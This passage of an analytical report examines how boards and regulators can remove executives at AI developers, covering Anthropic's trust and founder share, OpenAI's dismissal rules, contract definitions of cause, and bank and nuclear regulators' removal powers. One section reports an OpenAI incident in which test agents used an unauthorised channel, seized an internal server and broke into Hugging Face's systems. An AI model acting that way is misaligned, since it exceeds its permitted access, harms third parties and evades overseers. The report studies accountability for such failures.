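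In late October the Trust had four members and one vacancy, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

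Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have no financial stake in the company, which should make them freer than investors to act against a successful chief executive. But the founders helped to select the first trustees, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, so they would probably need advice before replacing directors over a technical dispute.

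### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders effectively control the other three seats. A company they own together holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues to the public. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two more founders to vote with them to control the share.

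With this share, the founders could not reverse a dismissal by replacing the directors who voted for it, as Eldon Klaassen tried to do at Allegro. They could keep electing Amodei to the board, but they have no vote on the Trust's four seats. Unless they can change the Trust's powers, the most they could do alone is keep three dissenting directors on the board.

Anthropic's founders may be able to change the Trust's powers with help from employees. The company has created another class of shares for employees, which carries votes on certain special matters. The number each employee holds depends largely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

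Before the listing, loops found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders do so, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. If thezvi is right, the listing weakened the Trust on this point. It also gave employees a formal role. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to reverse a dismissal, whereas Anthropic's might be able to help do so by voting. The exact majorities matter a great deal, because a rule that took weeks of meetings and a large supermajority would give the directors time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's board never had.

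The founders' power ends some time after their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders normally need cause to remove directors with staggered terms, so this could make the board harder to replace just as the founders lose control. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

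KSL also reports that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of its directors, so it need not have an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, though the Trust still has the final choice of its own four directors.

That same weekend, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the company could have a crisis like OpenAI's, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that such a crisis could happen there.

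The vote count supports Hadfield's view, since four directors chosen by people with no financial interest can dismiss the chief executive whenever they agree to. Israel's answer was sounder when the Trust had elected only one of five directors. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, which might make them slower to act but wouldn't stop them.

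### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX has the simplest position of the three companies. Musk is its chief executive, and its 2026 stock market listing concentrated power in him, whereas Anthropic's founders hold power jointly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. When one person both runs a company and controls the votes that elect its directors, as Klaassen did at Allegro, counting directors is of little use, because those who voted to dismiss that person could soon lose their seats.

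A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation can give shareholders the power to remove officers, and it could reserve that power for one class of shares. If the chief executive held most of the votes in that class, nobody inside the company could dismiss them without their consent. A safety lead at such a company who believed the chief executive was concealing a dangerous test result could tell the directors, but the directors could do little more than resign, object publicly or go to the authorities.

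Meta, another large AI developer, has long been the standard example of a listed company whose founder keeps special voting shares. For years it resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue. The case shows that outsiders can identify a real safety problem years before a company deals with it, and that the company's head has little reason to listen when they cannot win a vote. Ordinary voting rights might not have changed Meta's policy, because companies without a controlling founder also reject activist proposals.

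### How hard should removal be?

One argument for protecting a chief executive from dismissal is stability. Customers build products on these companies' models, and many looked for alternative suppliers during OpenAI's five days of turmoil. Hadfield said Anthropic wanted a structure under which the company would not "fall apart".

Another argument is that a developer that intends to give up revenue to delay a dangerous model needs leaders whom investors cannot punish for doing so. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Few people would believe that warning if shareholders could replace the board after a bad quarter.

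A rival may also try to take over an AI developer. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving its nonprofit special powers that it could use to block an unsolicited bid.

These are good reasons to keep investors and rivals from choosing the board, but the Foundation's special shares and the Trust's four seats already mostly prevent that. OpenAI's two-thirds rule instead protects Altman from the outside directors whose job is to supervise him. It would not have prevented the 2023 crisis, because all three of OpenAI's nonemployee directors at the time voted to dismiss him.

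The rule's defenders can argue that a broad majority makes a dismissal more likely to hold. The 2023 board had no votes to spare and lost its majority when Sutskever changed his mind. Directors who need six of eight votes must also persuade doubtful colleagues, and might discover gaps in their evidence while doing so. This argument has some merit, since the 2023 directors had not checked their most serious allegation. But a requirement to investigate before voting would achieve the same thing without letting three directors keep a chief executive in office against the other five.

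The chief executive may also influence who those three are. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, which appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. Sutskever had to wait for other directors to leave before a vote against Altman was feasible. With a two-thirds threshold, a critic on the board could have to wait even longer, while new directors joined with the chief executive's support. That risk is greatest when evidence against a chief executive builds up slowly, as evidence of dishonesty often does.

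Supporters of founder control sometimes cite financial evidence. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the gap probably arises because founders can more easily insist on special shares when investors badly want to own their companies. Share returns also do not measure whether a company stopped a dangerous product in time.

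Drecksler reports that most governance organisations regard supermajority rules as a way to entrench management, and that the share of S&P 500 companies with such rules had fallen to just over a third by 2024. That figure covers supermajority rules of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often boards require a supermajority of their own members to dismiss the chief executive.

The case for shielding Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders from shareholders is stronger than the case for shielding them from independent directors. If five of OpenAI's eight nonemployee directors lost confidence in Altman, a five-to-three vote would not be enough to dismiss him. If Kolter and Christiano joined them, they would have seven of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, enough to remove the three directors who had blocked the dismissal. A rule meant to make dismissal more orderly would then have pushed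 the majority to remove those directors before it could dismiss him.

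## What counts as a sufficient ground for removal

Delaware law lets a board dismiss a chief executive without giving a reason, so any ground is legally sufficient. But the reason affects how much the company must pay the executive, what the executive can contest, and whether staff and investors accept the decision. For these purposes, a ground is sufficient if the directors could prove it when challenged and a fair-minded outsider would agree that it justified the dismissal.

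### Five kinds of ground

A chief executive who lies to the board once may lose its confidence, breach a contract and show unfitness for the post. The directors would need different evidence for each of these grounds.

| Ground | What the remover must show | What the officer can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No reason needed | A valid vote by the people who hold the power | Whether the vote was valid, and what the company owes |
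| Loss of confidence | That the directors honestly no longer trust the officer to do the job | Whether that was their real reason |
| Cause | A fault on the contract's list, with whatever intent and harm the contract requires | Every element of the fault, and whether the board followed the agreed steps |
| Unfitness | That the officer lacks the honesty, competence or soundness the post needs | The facts, and what they reveal about future conduct |
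| Breach of a stated safety duty | That a written duty applied to this officer, who failed to meet it | Whether the duty covered the situation, and whether the officer had the information and authority to comply |

Companies do not always explain why a chief executive left, even when the stakes are high. On 8 November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, announced an independent investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) reports that the board accepted his resignation three days later and that neither the company's filing nor its press release gave a reason. Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* (2026) describes the same event as a removal. The filing and press release do not show whether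 the directors had found any fault.

Most boards that push out a chief executive do not allege misconduct. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), which scores departures for signs of pressure, estimates that companies forced out about a third of the chief executives who left between 2017 and 2025. Only about 1.6% of chief executives leaving companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, lost their posts amid misconduct allegations. Many of the others forced out probably missed financial targets or fell out with their directors, which is enough for a board to lose confidence in them.

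Loss of confidence is a weak ground for removal because critics can easily make a similar charge against the board. After OpenAI's board declared in 2023 that it had lost confidence in Altman, staff replied in a letter, quoted by Fan and Nguyen, that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Neither side gave readers any facts for deciding between the two judgements.

Unfitness is a harsher claim than loss of confidence, because it would be just as true of the person at another company, whereas a board can lose confidence in someone who would run a different business well. A single bad decision rarely proves unfitness, but a serious lie might. Regulators in some industries apply statutory tests of fitness, but at an AI developer the board usually makes that judgement.

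A stated safety duty is an obligation that the company has written down in advance for a particular post. For example, the rules might require the chief executive to give the Safety and Security Committee complete test results before a release. The company can choose whether a breach counts as cause, and it can word the duty so that carelessness is enough to breach it.

### How contracts define cause

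Even if the board can remove an officer at will, the officer's contract may promise severance pay unless the dismissal is for cause. The law firm Pillsbury (2019) advises boards that it is critical to define cause carefully, and *An Empirical Analysis of CEO Employment Contracts* treats the definition as one of five main issues in such contracts.

Law Insider's *Common use of Cause Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause found in 59 agreements, several of them at US banking companies. It covers an executive who is dishonest or incompetent, commits deliberate misconduct, profits personally from breaching a fiduciary duty, or intentionally neglects "stated duties". Wilful breaches of the law other than traffic offences also count, as do material breaches of the agreement. The officer can dispute almost all of these terms, including whether a false statement was dishonest or mistaken, whether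 a failure was intentional, and which duties the company had stated.

Other contracts give the officer more protection. Under one sample in ELinfonet's *Termination For Cause Provision*, missing performance targets is not cause by itself, although faults that the company discovers after the dismissal still count. Some agreements also require notice, a hearing at which the officer may bring a lawyer, and a vote of two thirds or three quarters of the whole board.

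Many of these clauses fit AI safety badly because they are based on harm to the company. In an executive agreement on CapEdge, a database of company filings, dishonesty is cause only if it poses "a substantial risk of material injury to the Company". Suppose a chief executive hid test results showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company profited from selling the model. The board could argue that the company would have been ruined if the results had come out, but it would then be justifying the removal by the risk to the company instead of the more important danger to the public.

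Some contracts use broader wording. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of By the Company for Cause Clause in Contracts* includes "material failure to comply with Company written policies", which on any ordinary reading would cover a developer's safety framework. A different agreement on CapEdge covers acts that the chief executive and board "reasonably judge to be likely to injure the operations or reputation" of the company. It gives the officer a chance to respond first, and if the chief executive is the one accused, their own judgement does not count.

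### Hard cases

Suppose the chief executive of Larch, the invented developer, falsely tells the board that the company's lawyers have excused a new model from safety review. Murati accused Altman of much the same thing. If Larch's chief executive knew the statement was false, the board has a sufficient ground on almost any definition, although she might still be entitled to severance if her contract's definition of cause requires injury to the company. She will probably say that she misunderstood the lawyers, so the directors must find out what the lawyers told her. Even if she was only careless, the board could reasonably stop trusting her, because it depends on her for information about safety, but it should then accuse her of carelessness rather than lying.

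Suppose Larch's chief executive reads the safety lead's objections to a release and overrides them. If Larch's framework resembles OpenAI's, she is entitled to do so, and a board that dismissed her for it would be punishing her for using authority it had given her. Directors who think she is wrong should halt the release. If she overrode the lead five times in a year and events proved the lead right twice, the board would have evidence about her judgement and might lose confidence in her. She could defend her decisions with the reasons she had recorded at the time. A rule requiring her to record them would therefore protect both her and the board, and if she ignored it, the board could prove the breach.

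A serious incident that happens despite reasonable precautions is a harder case, because people want someone to answer for the damage. The incident alone should not be a sufficient ground for removal. There is a respectable argument for holding the head of a company responsible regardless of fault, since a chief executive who will lose the post if anything goes wrong has a strong reason to look for risks nobody has mentioned. But that chief executive also has a reason to conceal an incident that outsiders haven't noticed, and an AI developer's board depends on early reports from inside. The directors should ask what the officer knew beforehand and what a careful person would have done with that knowledge.

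At an ordinary company, investors may be able to have a chief executive removed for delaying a release, because the directors can decide that they have lost confidence in the person's commercial judgement. Under OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions, a delay for safety reasons could not properly count against Altman. Contracts can be less protective, as some define cause to include refusing a lawful direction from the board. If Larch's directors ordered a release and the chief executive refused because she thought the model dangerous, she could lose her severance as well as her job. A list of safety grounds should therefore include an exception for delaying a release in good faith. Investors could still complain about slow growth without mentioning the delay, so directors would have to look at when the complaints began.

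In the last case, Larch's safety lead uses his power to block a release because of an assessment that turns out to be wrong. Suppose he blocks any model he thinks has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and that his estimates are accurate. Nine times out of ten, the model he blocked would not have caused one. If the board dismissed him the first time this happened, his successor would learn to approve nearly everything. The directors should instead ask whether he used the available evidence and corrected the assessment when colleagues found the error. A single honest error would not justify removing him, but repeated carelessness would, because a safety lead is of little use if nobody believes his warnings.

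### OpenAI's agent incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were models working on long tasks with access to software tools, and OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The decisions below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it in August.

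| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they decided | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Nothing that prompted an earlier response | An unnamed internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | That the evaluation need not stop | On-call response staff |
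| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | To take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and add restrictions | Incident responders |
| 7 July | New restrictions in place | To resume cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI names nobody |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | To stop the evaluation and tell Hugging Face | Incident responders |
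| 25 July | Findings of the continuing investigation | To stop all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI names nobody |

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, so the decision to resume on 7 July was the last clear chance to prevent the break-in. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the unauthorised channel or understand its significance at the time. But on-call staff had identified the channel on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month before that.

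OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter public account that they "should have". The second wording comes closer to admitting fault, but OpenAI qualified both with "the benefit of hindsight" and attributed the fault to its processes.

On the public facts, nobody's conduct meets a typical definition of cause. The on-call staff misjudged an alert, but there is no evidence that they did so wilfully. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement only partly helps OpenAI's leaders, because a person can knowingly break a rule without wishing anyone harm.

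It is also hard to find a stated safety duty that anyone breached. OpenAI has since said it will clarify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a similar rule, the responders to the 27 June alert would have had to stop the evaluation, because they had already traced the alert to real activity by the agents. No such rule applied at the time, so they had to rely on their own judgement.

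The remaining grounds for removing Altman are loss of confidence and removal without a reason. Directors could fault him for running highly capable models without the monitoring that OpenAI already used on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In his favour, the company disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, and he later slowed training and moved computing power to monitoring. "I think it is a good time to slow down," he said in an interview quoted by thezvi. Reasonable directors could decide to keep him given that record, and most of them probably would.

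The case against Heidecke, then head of safety systems, depends on whether the May or June warnings reached him and who decided that monitoring would not cover these evaluations. OpenAI has not published either fact. He had announced his departure days before the break-in. The directors would have had good reason to lose confidence in him if he had known about the warnings and done nothing, but if nobody told him, the fault lay mainly with whoever designed the reporting lines.

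New evidence could change these conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. An email showing that a senior leader understood the earlier warnings when approving the restart would support a claim of unfitness, and perhaps of wilful misconduct. Evidence that a leader had misled the Safety and Security Committee would do the same.

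### The argument for writing safety grounds down

The argument for a written list of grounds assumes that a company can describe serious safety misconduct before it happens, that written grounds make a dismissal easier to defend, and that staff and investors will then accept the dismissal more readily. The first two premises are fairly strong, but the third is doubtful.

Companies have already written new kinds of misconduct into executive contracts. According to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, a study by Rachel Arnow-Richman, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that the share of companies with a specific clause on harassment or discrimination rose between 2015 and 2020, the years around the #MeToo movement. But harassment already had a settled legal meaning, while AI developers are still discovering what can go wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident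 and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of models pursuing goals by means nobody had approved.

The grounds for removal should cover the conduct of people rather than models. Nobody had to foresee the agents' behaviour to write a rule requiring staff to pass on certain warnings within a day. Larch's list might cover knowingly giving directors false or incomplete test results, defying an order to halt a model, altering a safety record, and telling staff not to report a concern. It could not usefully include poor judgement about risk, which the board would have to treat as a question of confidence.

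Written grounds make a decision easier to defend because they turn a general accusation into a narrower question of fact. If OpenAI's 2023 board had had a written rule requiring notice of new products, it could have supported its complaint about ChatGPT's launch by proving only that Altman knew the rule and didn't notify the directors.

A list of grounds can also help when the main accusation is hard to prove. The law firm Proskauer discusses a company that suspected a multi-year financial fraud but perhaps lacked enough evidence that its chief executive was involved. The company dismissed the chief executive for cause anyway, apparently under a clause about refusing to follow the board's directions. An AI developer could likewise require officers to cooperate with safety investigations, so that it could remove a chief executive for withholding documents even if it could not prove the main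 accusation.

There is little direct evidence for the third premise, and the staff revolt of 2023 is a poor test of it because money was also at stake. A recent dispute suggests that citing a rule is not enough. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. The company did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with the Hugging Face incident, which Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate.

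Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside group assessing the incident. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, using access that it had given her for recruiting and that she had asked IT staff to remove. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, and the dispute continued inside the company after OpenAI named the policies. Staff are more likely to accept a written ground if they can also see the facts the company says meet it.

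### Objections

A list of grounds for removal may end up limiting the board. If Larch names four safety grounds and its chief executive does something equally dangerous that is not among them, her lawyers will argue that the board considered the matter and left it out. The board can prevent this legal problem by stating that the list does not restrict its power to remove officers for other reasons. It can then use the list to decide when an officer loses severance and when the directors must meet to consider removal. It is harder to keep directors from hesitating to act on a fault that nobody thought to include. A short list of broadly described acts would be less likely to cause this hesitation than a long one that appears complete.

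The objection that written grounds invite litigation is partly right. After the company Babcock dismissed an executive named Balles over his relationship with an employee, a court read his contract strictly. According to the law firm Sherin and Lodgen, the court held that breaking company policies was not enough for "gross insubordination", which required wilful disregard of a direct order. It also rejected Babcock's argument that it could skip the contract's opportunity to correct the conduct because correction was impossible. A board that relied on a vague reference to "the safety framework" could lose in the same way.

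Better drafting would help, and so would excluding irreversible acts, such as destroying test records, from any right of correction. If the board also keeps its ordinary power of removal, the officer will mostly be suing over money. Losing a severance case would harm an AI developer much less than keeping a chief executive who hides test results.

The most serious objection is that written grounds discourage candour. Inderst and Müller (2008) model a chief executive who has private information the board needs to decide whether to replace them. In the model, the board can get this information only by paying more in salary and severance, and it still replaces too few chief executives. Removing severance for safety failures could therefore make an officer less willing to report one. Lower-ranking staff may also keep quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs had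 a chilling effect on the company's open culture.

The list can meet much of this objection by punishing concealment and protecting disclosure. Larch's chief executive would keep her severance if she reported a failed safeguard within a day, even if the directors later replaced her, but would lose both her job and her severance if they found out she had hidden it. This gives her a reason to speak early, but no reason to come forward once she has concealed something. Larch could let her keep part of the severance if she corrects the record before anyone asks. Directors might dislike rewarding a late confession, but they would learn of the danger sooner.

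## How regulators remove officers in banking, nuclear power and medical testing

A board may be unwilling to use the safety grounds in its chief executive's contract, but in some industries a regulator can act instead. Bank supervisors can remove executives in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bar an engineer from all the work it licenses, and American law bars the owners and operators of a medical laboratory from the business for two years after the laboratory loses its certificate. The rules differ most in how much the regulator must prove about the individual. An American bank regulator generally has to show dishonesty or something close to recklessness, while the laboratory ban requires no finding of personal fault.

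### US banking: misconduct, effect and culpability

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the US Code, either agency can remove an officer, director, employee or controlling shareholder of a bank it supervises, or ban one who has already left. According to *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a chapter of the FDIC's enforcement manual, the agency must prove misconduct, a harmful effect and personal culpability. It must show that each is more likely than not.

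The closest banking equivalent to a case against a safety lead is the one against Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Wells Fargo's community bank, the division at the centre of the fake-accounts scandal. The OCC brought charges in January 2020, and in January 2025 the acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, banned her from banking and fined her $10 million. The right-hand column below sets the findings, as OCC (2025) summarised them, against the parts of the test.

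| Part of the test | Any one of these is enough | Russ Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Breaking a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator; an unsafe or unsound practice; a breach of fiduciary duty | Did not credibly challenge the incentive pay scheme, set up effective controls or escalate known or obvious risks; obstructed an OCC examination |
| Effect | Actual or probable loss or damage to the bank; actual or possible prejudice to depositors; gain to the individual | Contributed to misconduct throughout the bank that lasted until 2016 |
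| Culpability | Personal dishonesty; wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness | Obstruction points to dishonesty, and years of silence about known risks point to continuing disregard |

Most of these findings concern things she failed to do, so the test can apply to an officer whose job is to warn others but who keeps quiet. But the FDIC tells its staff not to infer culpability from a title. An officer may write a loan analysis without controlling what the directors see before they vote. The same would be true of a safety lead whose warnings a more senior manager left out of the board's papers.

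In October 2025, while Russ Anderson was appealing the order against her, the OCC agreed to drop the fine. Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025) reports that the deal also dropped the industry ban, but an OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency had restricted her from banking work. Both accounts can be right if the settlement limits her work in banking without formally banning her from the industry. Two other former Wells Fargo executives, who had faced payments of $8.5 million, settled for $150,000 in total, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

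Nine years had passed since the conduct ended. The leniency may be due to the new Comptroller, who took office in July 2025, to the risk of losing the appeal, or to both. Either way, a ban based mainly on a risk officer's failure to challenge her colleagues proved hard to defend to the end.

Plain fraud is a simpler case. In June 2026 the OCC banned Danny Seibel, the former chief executive of the First National Bank of Lindsay in Oklahoma, with his consent (RegReport, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026). Seibel had pleaded guilty to bank fraud, and his conduct had made the bank insolvent (Traders Union, *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order*, 2026). His crime meets the misconduct and dishonesty parts of the test for a ban, and the insolvency meets the effect part. But the ban came twenty months after the bank failed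 in October 2024.

Contested cases take even longer. First National Bank of Edinburg, Texas, failed in 2013, and the OCC brought its case against former officers and directors in 2017. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in September 2025, in an opinion by Wiener (2025). Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025) reports that the court upheld industry bans and $250,000 in penalties. The officers had helped devise strategies to satisfy regulators and keep the bank from failing, but that aim did not protect them.

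For some faults, a regulator can remove a bank officer or director without proving effect or culpability. One such fault is knowing that someone else at the bank has committed certain money-laundering crimes and doing nothing to correct it. The equivalent at Larch would be an executive who learned that a colleague had falsified a safety test and left the result in the file.

### What a banking ban does, and who receives one

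A banned person may not take part in any way in the affairs of any federally insured bank. This includes voting for directors, so a banned controlling shareholder could not lawfully respond by replacing the board, as Klaassen tried to do at Allegro.

The FDIC's manual gives no standard length for a ban. A banned person can ask the agency to end the ban, or to permit one vote, a series of transactions or a job at a named bank. Applicants have to show that they are fit to take part in a bank's affairs and would not endanger it or damage public confidence. The agency does not consider it sufficient to argue that the original order was wrong.

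The two agencies use the power often. The OCC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) reports 54 removal and prohibition orders in fiscal year 2024. Its next annual report, published by the Treasury's inspector general (Treasury OIG (2026)), reports 40 in fiscal 2025, when the OCC supervised 1,010 institutions. The FDIC's annual report for 2025 lists 43 removal and prohibition actions in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The person consented in 32 of the 2025 actions, and the other four were notices that the FDIC intended to seek an order.

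Many of these orders concern ordinary theft. All five people the OCC banned in September 2025 were former employees of TD Bank, Wells Fargo or PNC Bank who had committed fraud, theft or misappropriation, according to GRC Report's *OCC's September Enforcement Actions Put the Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct* (2025). Two of them had stolen more than $40,000 from cash machines. In January 2026 the agency banned a Wells Fargo branch operations manager for embezzling more than $800,000 (OCC (2026)). The yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of how often regulators act against people who run banks. They also leave out chief executives who resign after examiners complain to the board, because no order follows.

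Most of the people named here had left their banks before the regulator banned them. In practice the power is used more to keep people from returning to banking than to remove them from office. A procedure that ends years after the event would be of little immediate use if an AI developer's chief executive were about to release a dangerous model. Regulators, however, have a separate power to suspend a banker while a case is pending.

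### The 2026 rule on unsafe practices

On 1 September 2026 the OCC and the FDIC published a rule that for the first time defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the kinds of misconduct in the removal test. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), in force since 2 November, a practice has to be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

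The agencies had proposed to apply the definition to individuals as well as banks. They kept the older standards for individuals after commenters warned that the change would impede cases against people at large banks, where one person can rarely do material harm to the whole institution. Under the proposal, an officer could have approved careless loans at a large bank without consequence, then moved to a small one and done the same. Contracts that define cause for dismissal by harm to the company have the same weakness, since a rich AI developer could easily absorb the cost of an incident.

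Critics also objected to the word "likely". Some argued that it would stop examiners from addressing low-probability, high-impact risks, and others argued that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent. The agencies kept the word, replying that a merely possible harm should not be enough. They added that examiners can still issue a lesser warning, a "matter requiring attention", when harm is reasonably foreseeable.

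The agencies' position is defensible for loans, since a bank has to take risks to do business and most bad loans do limited damage. It would fit AI poorly, because a safety lead may want to stop a release over a one in fifty chance that it helps someone start an epidemic, and that outcome is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The older test for individuals is more flexible, since it requires only that the conduct "could" prejudice depositors.

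### Britain: approval before the appointment

American regulators approve new bank executives in advance mainly when a bank is in trouble. In 2025, the FDIC received 65 requests to appoint directors or senior officers at weak banks it supervises, and refused two. In 2024, it approved all 81 requests.

In Britain, under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial firm generally cannot give someone a designated senior role, such as chief executive or head of risk, until a regulator has approved that person. For the largest firms the regulator is usually the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, and for most others it is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regulator applies a fit and proper test of honesty, competence and financial soundness. The firm must also submit a statement of the person's responsibilities.

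That statement matters because of the duty of responsibility, which has applied to senior bankers since 2016. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in an area that a senior manager was responsible for, the regulator can discipline the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament first legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but repealed that version before it took effect. Even so, the British duty covers ordinary carelessness, which would usually not meet the American test for a ban.

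The regulator may fine or publicly censure someone who breaches this duty. It can remove someone from a role by withdrawing its approval if it no longer considers the person fit and proper for that role. A prohibition order under section 56 of the Act can bar the person from some or all regulated roles at every firm.

Two cases against Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, illustrate the difference. In 2018 the regulators fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited, and he kept his job. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior roles in finance for approving a letter to the regulator that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the accompanying fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million.

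The regulators thus treated trying to unmask a whistleblower as a serious lapse after which a chief executive could keep the job, but treated misleading the regulator as evidence of unfitness. That ranking is open to question, especially for an AI developer that depends on warnings from its own staff. Staley had left Barclays in 2021, so this ban too came after the officer had gone.

In July 2025, the British government and both regulators proposed making the regime lighter. They proposed requiring advance approval for fewer roles and replacing the statutory rules under which firms certify their less senior staff each year. The Treasury said it aimed to halve the burden on firms. The proposals mostly concern how people enter and hold posts, and regulators could still withdraw approval and ban individuals.

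### The euro area: removal without proof of misconduct

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Article 16 of the 2013 regulation that gave it this task allows it to remove a member of a bank's management body "at any time" if the person does not meet the legal requirements for the post. These cover reputation, knowledge and experience, conflicts of interest, and enough time for the work.

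The ECB therefore does not have to show that anyone lost money or behaved dishonestly. A director who behaved honourably could still fail the test if other commitments came to leave too little time for the bank. The power is broader than the American one, but it has a narrower effect on the individual because removal covers only the post at that bank and does not itself ban the person from the industry. Another bank that later proposed the same person would still have to explain what had happened. Formal removals are a small part of the ECB's work because it assesses members when they are appointed, and banks tend to withdraw candidates who look likely to fail.

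A test like the ECB's would work for removing an AI developer's safety lead who was honest but not competent enough for the job. It would also give a regulator much more scope to remove someone for bad reasons, since an official who disliked a chief executive could dispute their "suitability" more easily than make up a fraud allegation.

### Nuclear power: deliberate misconduct

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can issue an order barring a person from licensed work for a set period if they breach its rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5. The rule applies to individual employees and contractors as well as to the companies that hold licences. It prohibits deliberately doing something that causes a violation of the Commission's requirements, or would have caused one if undetected. It also prohibits knowingly giving the Commission or the licence holder inaccurate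 or incomplete information on a point that matters to the Commission.

A case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio tested the rule. In autumn 2001 the company overstated, in answers to the Commission's questions, how well it had inspected the lid of the reactor vessel, and the Commission let the plant keep running into February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel, down to a thin inner lining. In January 2006 the Commission barred David Geisen, the plant's former manager of design engineering, from licensed work for five years for his part in those answers.

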